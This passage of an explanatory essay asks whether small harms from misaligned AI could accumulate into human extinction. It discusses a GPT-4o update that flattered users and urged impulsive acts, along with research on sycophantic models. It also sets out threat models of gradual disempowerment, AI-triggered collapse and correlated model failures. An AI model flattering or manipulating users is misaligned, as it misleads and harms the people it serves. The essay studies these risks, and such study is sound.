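# Could small harms from misaligned AI add up to human extinction over decades or centuries?

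## What the claim says and which outcomes it could mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most accounts describe a takeover in which misaligned systems (those whose behaviour departs from what their developers or users want) quickly seize effectively all power. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

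A smaller literature describes a slower route, in which AI systems that are indifferent to people do many small harms that accumulate over decades or centuries until humanity is powerless or extinct. In October 2026, CBS News reported researchers' warnings about one version of this idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

An update to GPT‑4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, illustrates the kind of harm in question. Released on 25 April 2025, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not intended the change in behaviour. During training, developers score a model's answers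 and adjust the model to earn higher scores, and OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the score it had mainly relied on, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers they like, which is weak evidence that the answers did them any good.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel and to mend it. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic model. The harm to any one person was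 probably slight.

Several steps separate a quarrel that nobody patches up from the death of every human being. The harms have to accumulate instead of fading. As they do, institutions have to weaken, or people have to lose their influence over those institutions to AI. Everyone has to fail to reverse the process while they still can. And people's loss of power has to lead to their extinction. The route needs all of these steps, so it is at most as likely as the least likely one. In the GPT‑4o episode, the process stopped almost at once because OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. But the update had an extreme form of a fault that Cheng and colleagues found to be widespread in a milder form.

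### Misalignment without hostility

The updated GPT‑4o was misaligned in the plainest sense, since it behaved in ways its developers did not want, but it was not hostile to anyone. The central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is that an AI catastrophe does not require consciousness, hostility or intent to harm. Either a badly specified objective or unsafe incentives in the organisation running the system can be enough.

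An indifferent system gives human welfare no weight and harms people only as a side effect of other aims. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligence that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked it to solve the problem.

How far the harm would go depends partly on whether the AI is hostile or indifferent to people. A hostile system would have a reason to pursue survivors. An indifferent one would have a reason to hurt people only where they, or something they need, got in the way of its goal, and it might leave whole regions alone because nothing there was useful to it. But it would have no reason to stop if the side effects became severe.

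Real systems rarely fit the definition exactly. OpenAI also designed GPT‑4o to be useful and respectful, so its training presumably gave human welfare some weight, but too little. Such a fault counts as mild misalignment if it lasts and the system neither seeks power nor sabotages attempts to correct it.

### Three endpoints

People who write about AI "eliminating humanity" can mean very different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three. Extinction means no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost its influence over the course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may be numerous, healthy and rich. All three count as existential catastrophes and they can overlap, but showing that one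 is likely does not show that the others are.

If automated power grids and supply chains failed worldwide and billions of people starved, that would be evidence of collapse but would not prove extinction. People live in very different places and some depend little on infrastructure, so extinction would require a further cause that reached the survivors. A collapse might well make extinction more likely. Bostrom, writing about nuclear war, left open whether humans living in stone-age conditions would be more resilient than other animal species.

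If industry and government stayed broken for three hundred years, the collapse could still be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential capacities can remain reduced for centuries while recovery is still possible. Nor would the survivors necessarily be disempowered, since they might be poor farmers who run their own affairs far from any working computer.

The final possible outcome is permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. AI systems could make every important decision in business and government, with no way for people to ever undo the arrangement, while ten billion people live long, comfortable lives and hold elections that change nothing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but their living standards hold, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can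 no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. An argument that disempowerment leads to death has to include the absolute kind as a step.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set out the bookkeeping in terms of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

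where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. With made-up figures of 10% for P(C) and 90% for Q, the first term comes to 1%. The second term covers existential outcomes that arrive without any such catastrophe, and a slow slide into disempowerment belongs there. An analyst who looks only for disasters has in effect set that term to zero. Nor can anyone generally find Q by multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, since the three need not be independent: a population that has lost control of its institutions may also be worse at surviving a famine.

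### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts the risks by how the damage happens. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

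Kasirzadeh's main example of the decisive view is a passage from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh objects that this framing leaves out a causal pathway. Researchers usually classify misinformation, surveillance and job losses as "social" or "ethical" risks, separate from existential ones, and so do not ask whether these risks could build up into an existential one. Kasirzadeh compares this possible build-up to climate change, where each emission seems minor but emissions together may change the climate irreversibly.

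This disagreement is partly about words. Kasirzadeh's definition ends with a triggering event, and Ord could reply that the trigger is the decisive moment. The disagreement is also about causes, specifically whether people would have survived the trigger without the earlier harms. If they would have, a government that prepares only for large disasters has prepared for the wrong thing. The accumulative hypothesis ends in unrecoverable collapse, so the claim that extinction would follow needs a further argument.

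### Where the idea comes from

In 2002, Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into a technologically far more advanced "posthuman" form. In a shriek, human life reaches a posthuman form, but it is a very narrow and mostly undesirable version of what was possible. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

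Slow extinction caused by AI fits Bostrom's scheme badly. He put a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, and the only slow killing among the whimpers is done by aliens, who need a long time because the civilisation they are conquering has spread so far through space. Later writers took up the idea of a drift that becomes hard to stop once it starts. Bostrom thought near-term choices might decide whether it ever does.

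*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a whimper much closer to the present. People use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure, such as profit or reported crime, and human intentions have less and less influence on events. People do get richer for a while, and there may be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Humanity survives this whimper and spreads through the stars, but its present values are only one force among many. Christiano also describes a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence fail or defect together during a crisis.

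Kasirzadeh added the trigger and a systems analysis of how disruptions spread, illustrated by a scenario set in 2040. Kulveit and colleagues, who count Bostrom, Christiano and Kasirzadeh among their predecessors, give an account that requires no trigger. In it, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, and the catastrophe is the permanent loss of that influence. The best-known works on gradual AI risk thus mostly warn of disempowerment or collapse, and none of these four makes gradual human extinction its central claim.

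### One system or many

The term "gradual AI risk" covers two different claims. One concerns a single system, or a family of similar ones, with a fault whose side effects last. Social media feeds are a modest present-day example, since they can rank posts by how likely they are to attract clicks and replies without accounting for how reading them affects people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares Twitter's ranking of this kind with a chronological feed. In that comparison, the ranked tweets expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to political opponents and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents.

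Switching a system off does not always undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the same platform, by then called X, to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction and led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the algorithm off. A change of political opinion is not in itself a harm, however, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on dislike between the parties, which does not fit well with the earlier result.

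The other claim concerns many systems that change society together, and it does not require any of them to be misaligned. If a firm and its competitors replace their accountants with software that keeps the books perfectly, and a government does the same with its clerks, every system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is still a problem because economies and states have served people largely because they depended on people, and that dependence is going away.

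The same evidence can therefore count heavily against one claim and hardly at all against the other. OpenAI withdrew a bad update within three days, which is a reason to think that developers will often catch a fault in a single model, but not that thousands of firms and governments would jointly give up systems that work.

### How slow is gradual?

Authors who agree that the process would be gradual differ widely on how long it would take, and several give no number. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the shortest estimate. He estimates that humanity will lose control mostly between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people will die between 2040 and 2050. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 suggests a similar pace, but Kasirzadeh also graphs the two kinds of risk on a time axis without units and says the real timing is uncertain.

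Few writers explicitly argue that the process would take centuries. Bostrom wrote only that a whimper might take "relatively long". Christiano gives no dates, though his story presumably takes centuries, since human values are still fading in it as people settle other stars. The idea that it would take centuries comes mostly from extending the mechanism forward, and writers who give dates expect something closer to two decades.

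Which part of the claim is hardest to believe depends on how fast the harms are supposed to add up. Over fifteen years, legislatures and courts would have little time to respond, but small harms would also have little time to accumulate, so they would have to be numerous or not so small. Over three centuries, even a tiny yearly loss could become enormous, but people would have ten generations to notice it. A fault in a single AI model would also have to persist through many replacements of that model, or cause damage that continued without it.

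## When small harms add up and when they level off

Whether a tiny yearly harm becomes enormous depends on what happens in later years. A small chance of disaster may recur every year, people may repair damage at a steady rate, or the damage may weaken their ability to repair it. Simple mathematics describes each case. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

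### A small chance every year

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Write p for the hazard rate and n for the number of years. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, so if p never changes, the chance of getting through all n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives a total risk of about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does the same calculation for a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The catastrophe Gan considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not mean extinction.

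If the rate stays at 0.1% for ten years and then halves every decade, the first decade contributes about 1%, the next 0.5%, and the next 0.25%, and the total never passes about 2%. If the rate starts at 1% a year and also halves every decade, the total levels off at about 18%. A constant rate of 0.1% reaches the same total after about 200 years. A rate that starts at only 0.01% and doubles every decade reaches a total of about 65% within a century. The trend matters more than the starting rate because it determines whether the total levels off.

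Whether the risk from AI would keep adding up or level off depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates state hazard, which accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, from step hazard, which accrues with every gain in capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes a similar split and gives the two equal weight in its main scenario. If all the danger were step hazard, no more risk would accrue once capability stopped rising. Risk can therefore build up over centuries only if it is mostly state hazard or if capability keeps rising for that long.

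Safety research lowers the rate. In Gan's model, what researchers learn today also protects against later, stronger systems, and a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. But Gan fitted that figure to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the same scenario, the strongest model would need nearly six halvings to meet a regulator's limit.

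A rate can also fall and then stop falling. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasters' predictions to estimate the annual rate of genetically engineered pandemics, allowing for an especially dangerous period in the coming decades. After that period, the predictions of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) imply a rate of 0.05% a year, and those of experts in the field imply 0.13%. Nobody could tell these two rates apart within a lifetime, but if they stayed constant for a thousand years, they would give a 39% and a 73% chance of at least one such pandemic.

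The formula also treats p as known, but for AI it is not. Suppose the true annual rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero, so that the average is 0.1%. Over a century the total risk is about 9%, much as before. Over a thousand years it is 43%, not 63%, because in half of the cases there was never any danger. A family of AI systems either has a lasting, dangerous fault or doesn't, and this isn't decided anew each year. Compounding an average guess over many centuries therefore tends to overstate the risk.

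Only exposure to the hazard builds up in this model. Because the hazard rate is constant, society is no more fragile in the nine-hundredth year than in the first. The model therefore fits repeated chances of a decisive catastrophe better than the accumulation of small harms.

### Damage that people repair

Small harms can only accumulate if they fall on something shared, which is why a million headaches do not add up to one death. Many small losses of trust, however, might weaken a country's courts, and each engineer who retires without being replaced leaves fewer people who can run a power grid by hand.

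Call the amount of damage to some shared thing H. Suppose that AI adds an amount h each year and that people repair a fraction r of whatever damage exists. The yearly change in damage, written dH/dt, is then

dH/dt = h − rH

Damage H grows at first because there is little to repair. The yearly repair rH grows with it until it matches the yearly harm h, and damage levels off at h/r. With h = 2 and r = 0.1, that level is 20. Starting from zero, damage reaches 12.6 after ten years and 19.9 after fifty, then barely grows over the next thousand.

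Small yearly harms add up without limit only when there is no repair. With r = 0, a yearly harm of 2 adds up to 200 in a century and 2,000 in a millennium. If 1% of the accumulated damage is repaired each year (r = 0.01), the total reaches about 126 in a century and never exceeds 200. Even very slow repair limits the total, though that limit may be more damage than any society could withstand.

The limit, h/r, can also change. If twice as many firms and schools come to rely on a faulty kind of system, h may double, which would double the limit. The repair rate, r, probably varies widely from one harm to another. OpenAI quickly withdrew its sycophantic update, but X's algorithmic feed still affected whom people followed after they had switched it off.

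The total risk of a catastrophe can keep growing after the damage levels off. Suppose that each unit of damage adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Damage that levels off at 20 units then creates a 0.02% chance of catastrophe each year, which adds up to 2% over a century and 18% over a thousand years.

### Repair that weakens as damage grows

People repair institutions by using other institutions. If a faulty benefits system wrongly cuts off thousands of families, they need courts, journalists and competent officials to put it right, and those may be in poor shape too. A simple way to represent this is

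dH/dt = h − rH(1 − H/K)

where K is the level of damage at which repair stops altogether. When H is small, the bracket is close to 1 and repair works as before. When H reaches K, the bracket is zero. Yearly repair therefore rises with damage, peaks when H is half of K, and then declines. Its peak is rK/4, and that is the most yearly harm a society can absorb.

With r = 0.1 and K = 100, repair peaks at 2.5. If h = 2, damage that starts from zero settles near 28. If h = 3, harm always exceeds repair, so damage grows without limit. If repair stayed proportional to damage, increasing h from 2 to 3 would only raise the level where damage settles from 20 to 30.

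| Years from the start | Damage with steady repair, h = 3 | Damage with weakening repair, h = 2 | Damage with weakening repair, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 13 | 20 |
| 25 | 28 | 21 | 35 |
| 50 | 30 | 26 | 49 |
| 75 | 30 | 27 | 63 |
| 100 | 30 | 27 | 92 |

For the first decade, a harm of 3 a year looks almost the same whether repair is steady or weakening. In the runaway case, damage grows by 3 a year at the start but by only about 0.5 a year around the fiftieth year, because repair is then at its peak. Someone who plotted the damage at that point would see a curve that had been flattening for fifty years, and might well mistakenly report that the problem was nearly under control.

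The longer people wait, the more they have to cut the yearly harm. Cutting h from 3 back to 2 brings damage down again only while H is below about 72, which is the case for the first 86 years. Above that level, yearly repair is less than 2, so the same cut fails. After a century, with damage at 92, people would have to bring the yearly harm below about 0.7 to stop damage from rising.

A sudden shock, like a long delay, can push damage past the point of no return. With h = 2, damage rests near 28 and the point of no return is 72, so it takes a shock of more than 44. With h = 2.4, damage rests at 40 and the point of no return is 60, so a shock of just over 20 is enough. This drop in the size of the shock needed is close to what Kasirzadeh means by a loss of resilience.

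The equation shows how a tipping point would work, but not whether society has one. Kasirzadeh writes of "critical thresholds" but leaves their values to other work. Without values for r and K, nobody can say whether a given amount of AI harm is a tenth of the tolerable level or ten times it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when AI speeds up AI research, positive feedback need not lead to runaway growth, since other limits may stop it. The same caution applies to damage. Repair might even get stronger as damage grows, because people who put up with a small nuisance will often organise against a large one. Damage would then level off below h/r.

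### Ozone, carbon dioxide and lost habitat

Many people have caused environmental harms a little at a time, mostly without meaning to, and these cases turned out very differently from one another.

Compounds containing chlorine and bromine thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to restrict these compounds, and the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of them. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level. The organisation expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. In the model's terms, governments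 cut h to almost nothing, but r is so small that repair over the Antarctic takes about eighty years from the signing of the treaty.

Even this success is incomplete, because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% of them escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this exempt use are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says that such emissions and space debris could delay it by up to ten years.

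The trend is also hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 ozone hole was among the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Scientists can estimate that difference because they understand the chemistry and have measured the hole for decades, but nobody has a comparable record of trust in institutions or of people's ability to manage without AI.

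Carbon dioxide is still accumulating in the air. Its concentration in 2025 was 53% above the 1750 level, according to Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026). The yearly increase has grown from 0.8 parts per million in the 1960s to 2.4 in the decade to 2020 and 2.8 in the latest year. The gas stays in the air long enough to affect the climate for centuries. There are also signs that natural absorption is weakening. Land absorbed less carbon during the strong El Niño of 2023–24, though its absorption has since recovered, and a WMO scientist quoted by Xinhua warned of a growing risk that the ocean will absorb less. Carbon dioxide kept accumulating while scientists measured it and published the figures, which shows that a harm can keep growing even when it is not hidden.

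The consequences of habitat loss can lag far behind the cause. When farmers clear most of a forest, many species survive at first in the patches that remain. Some of those populations are too small to last, and they die out over the following decades or centuries from inbreeding, bad seasons or chance. Ecologists call these delayed extinctions an extinction debt. By a common rule of thumb, the number of species is proportional to the area raised to the power of about 0.25, so losing 90% of a forest eventually eliminates about 44% of its species. Surveyors would still find most of those species in the year after the clearing. People can prevent some of the extinctions by restoring the forest before the species die out.

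A fault that a developer can remove is like the ozone case, but the repair is much faster. Losing a skill may be more like losing a forest. If hospitals stopped training doctors to read scans because software did it better, older doctors could still step in for thirty years, and the hospitals would notice the loss only after the last of those doctors retired.

### When copies fail together

Engineers often improve safety by using several systems instead of one. Suppose that ten banks each use their own fraud detector, and each detector fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten banks use copies of one model with the same fault, the detectors fail together, and the chance is one in a hundred.

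The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but at least one detector fails on about 10% of days when they are independent, against 1% when they are copies. Sharing a model therefore concentrates the harm on fewer days. That makes little difference if repair is steady, but it can be decisive if repair weakens with damage. In the example with K = 100, damage from a harm of 2 a year settles near 28. The same average harm arriving as a single shock of 100 every fifty years would stop all repair the first time it struck.

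Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for reliance on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and showed that each decision-maker can have good reason to adopt a shared scoring rule, even though the correlated errors leave society worse off. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but other employers that use the same software are likely to reject them too.

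Buying from several companies helps less than one might hope, because their models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known answers, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures probably overstate the problem, because some answers may have leaked into the training data, and any two sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens. Studies that allow for chance agreement provide better evidence. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), they also find that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

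The overlap matters most when one model checks another. If a model that writes software leaves a flaw in 10% of programs and an independent checker misses 10% of flaws, 1% of programs are released with a flaw. If the checker has exactly the same blind spots as the writer, 10% are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program, and the versions' failures overlapped substantially. AI did not create this problem, since the experiment repeated one by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers working separately had also made overlapping mistakes. But a few models can now write a large share of the world's software, which no group of human programmers ever did.

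However, a developer can repair all copies of a model at once. When OpenAI withdrew its update, it did not have to persuade users one at a time. An obvious fault is therefore both more dangerous and easier to fix when every copy shares it. A shared fault is more worrying when nobody notices it because there is no unaffected system to compare the copies with.

### From damage to deaths

In the runaway example, the equation sends damage to infinity after about 122 years, but real damage stops when there is nothing left to damage. Once H passes K, the repair term turns negative and repair adds to the harm, which suggests that the equation no longer applies. If H measures the decline of courts, the worst case is a country with no working courts, and people have lived in such countries.

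The AI systems causing the harm may also fail before humanity dies out. They need electricity, chips and people or machines to maintain them. If the damage spread to the power supply, many of them would stop, h would fall and some recovery might begin. This limit would disappear if AI systems could keep their own supplies running without human help, so whether small harms lead to extinction depends partly on how self-sufficient those systems become.

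Even permanent damage to institutions would not be enough to cause extinction. Something would also have to keep deaths above births in every surviving population until nobody was left.

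## Weakened institutions and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse that people cannot recover from. She describes step by step how AI could cause such a collapse, but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Four stages and three subsystems

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which treats something like an economy as a set of parts that affect one another. An initial disturbance, such as a bug in an AI model, spreads through a network to whatever depends on that model, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.

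In the third stage, the effects grow as they spread. If a shop's software overestimates demand, for example, its suppliers may build factories that nobody needs. The effects can also make the original problem worse. In the last stage, the system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly, as in the earlier equation where repair weakens as damage grows. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

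She applies the four stages to three parts of society. In the economy, AI replaces people in routine office jobs, and most of the gains go to those who can already afford to adapt, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. In politics, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and it responds by watching them more closely. Military uses of AI change the balance of power between countries, which affects what kinds of AI they develop next. Problems in one part can also cause problems in another. For instance, people who lose their jobs may turn against their government, and a frightened government may spend more on weapons.

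In this scenario, many AI systems each disrupt only a few parts of society directly, and the danger comes from how those disruptions combine. These systems are weaker than the one in a typical takeover story, where a single superintelligent system disrupts every part of society.

### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with "the perfect storm MISTER", a story set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The story is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and its figures are invented.

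In the story, AI assistants help run daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch almost everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

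Kasirzadeh describes these harms mostly one at a time, but each could worsen the next. People who cannot agree on what is true will struggle to agree on how to protect their power grid. Repeated attacks on the grid give governments a reason to increase surveillance, and surveillance discourages people from protesting when they lose their jobs. Unemployment gives propagandists an angry audience. A basic income might help, but in her scenario companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it.

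The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without electricity. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, crash, and people riot. Years of faked news have left them too distrustful to work together to restore order. AI errors that hardly mattered in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Every government is busy with its own crisis, so nobody coordinates a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that the collapse might be irreversible.

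This ending doesn't involve the pathogens, although a disease could reach people who live far from any power grid. Much of the harm is deliberate. Criminals and governments use AI against people, and somebody organises the attack on the grids. The scenario therefore illustrates how accumulated harms might end in collapse better than it illustrates how merely indifferent AI systems might cause one. A version with indifferent AI would need a different trigger, such as a faulty update that reached many grid operators on the same day.

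### From many harms to one collapse

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's commentary *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (*Philosophy of AI*) gives the 2008 financial crisis as a real example of hidden fragility. For decades before the crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, the system kept absorbing shocks, and regulators saw no failures that might have prompted stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock could spread from bank to bank and cause a crisis that no single bank had planned or controlled.

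Vredenburgh is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who describe ways humanity might survive AI. In one, a serious accident persuades people to ban dangerous systems. Vredenburgh thinks this is less likely to work against accumulative risk, because a society that absorbs every shock until it is close to collapse may not have such an accident in time. In another, AI stops improving for technical reasons. That would not be enough, because the danger comes partly from how widely people use AI, and they could keep deploying existing systems in banks and armies.

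The precautionary principle, which says roughly that decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, might not help either. Officials who consider each new use of AI separately would approve it, because the benefit is clear and the added risk tiny, but they might refuse if they considered all the uses together. Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify which approach to take. She suggests learning from central banks, which since the financial crisis have used stress tests to check whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. Researchers would still have to develop a comparable test for a society's dependence on AI.

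The financial system recovered from the 2008 crisis largely because governments and central banks rescued it from outside. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the rescuers must fail too, in every major region. The scenario attributes their failure to distrust and war. Those are possible reasons, but countries have often experienced both without losing the ability to restore electricity.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered when past civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID‑19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence for a worldwide collapse, because people also used those connections to share research and ship vaccines.

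The size of the trigger is another difficulty. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough to cause collapse once society is fragile, but the attack in her scenario is enormous. A blackout cannot spread through power lines from North America to Europe, so the attackers have to defeat separate grids at the same time. That would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from the scenario how much the earlier harms contributed. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to simulate the process.

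Luisa Rodriguez asked experts about a much deadlier shock for *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial food, water and power, failing together for more than six months. Most thought this exceedingly unlikely even if half of humanity died, provided that infrastructure and the climate were undamaged. They found temporary regional failures more plausible. Some researchers, including Lewis Dartnell, who has written a book on rebuilding civilisation, disagreed, arguing that companies and governments have made many systems more efficient but also more fragile.

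One expert told Rodriguez that the world economy might collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, though she could not find a written source for the figure. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation has eliminated almost that share of jobs, but machines do the work and would continue until the blackout stopped them. By then, many people might have forgotten how to do it themselves. This possible loss of skills is perhaps the best reason to think the earlier harms would make the blackout worse.

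### The shocks of autumn 2026

Two recent episodes offer a limited test of how far failures spread. The first involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. On 21 October, the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released emergency fixes for two flaws that were more than a decade old.

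By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, and Japanese banks had gone offline. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that no attempt had yet succeeded, according to Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no mass exploitation on 26 October. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack.

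The flaws still did some harm. Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm alleged that a Chinese group had used the flaws to breach servers affiliated with the US government. A new flaw then reopened the same route of attack in November, according to Arghire (2026) in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

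By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because a low number of victims could mean either that defenders stopped a serious threat or that the threat was never serious.

The second episode was a run of outages in November. On the 11th, a failure during a server upgrade helped interrupt Microsoft's email and office software worldwide. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on the 16th. The next day, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency all had problems.

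*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. The cluster of outages set off panic buying anyway, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026).

The NSA's outage was connected to the PHP flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching that followed the PHP alert. If so, people used AI to find a flaw and hurried to repair it, and the repair caused an outage. That is a small example of the kind of spread Kasirzadeh describes, and nothing suggests it went further.

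Both episodes caused wide disruption and people contained them, which is some evidence that society in 2026 could absorb shocks of this size. However, engineers worked on each system while electricity, telephones and most other services were still available, and Kasirzadeh's trigger would disable many of those services at once. The episodes also provide little evidence about misaligned AI, because the PHP flaws were old human mistakes and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

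Recovering from one shock doesn't guarantee recovering from the next, since the banks also coped with small failures before 2008. Recovery time may be a better guide. In the earlier equation with weakening repair, the damage from a small shock halves in about 15 years if AI adds a harm of 2 a year, but in about 35 years if AI adds 2.4. It would be worrying if people took longer and longer to recover from similar outages, but two episodes a few weeks apart are too few to show such a trend.

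### From collapse to no recovery

Even if civilisation collapsed everywhere, people might rebuild it. Rodriguez judges how likely each of three catastrophes is to cause extinction within about a generation, starting from a world population of about eight billion.

| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage | Exceedingly unlikely |
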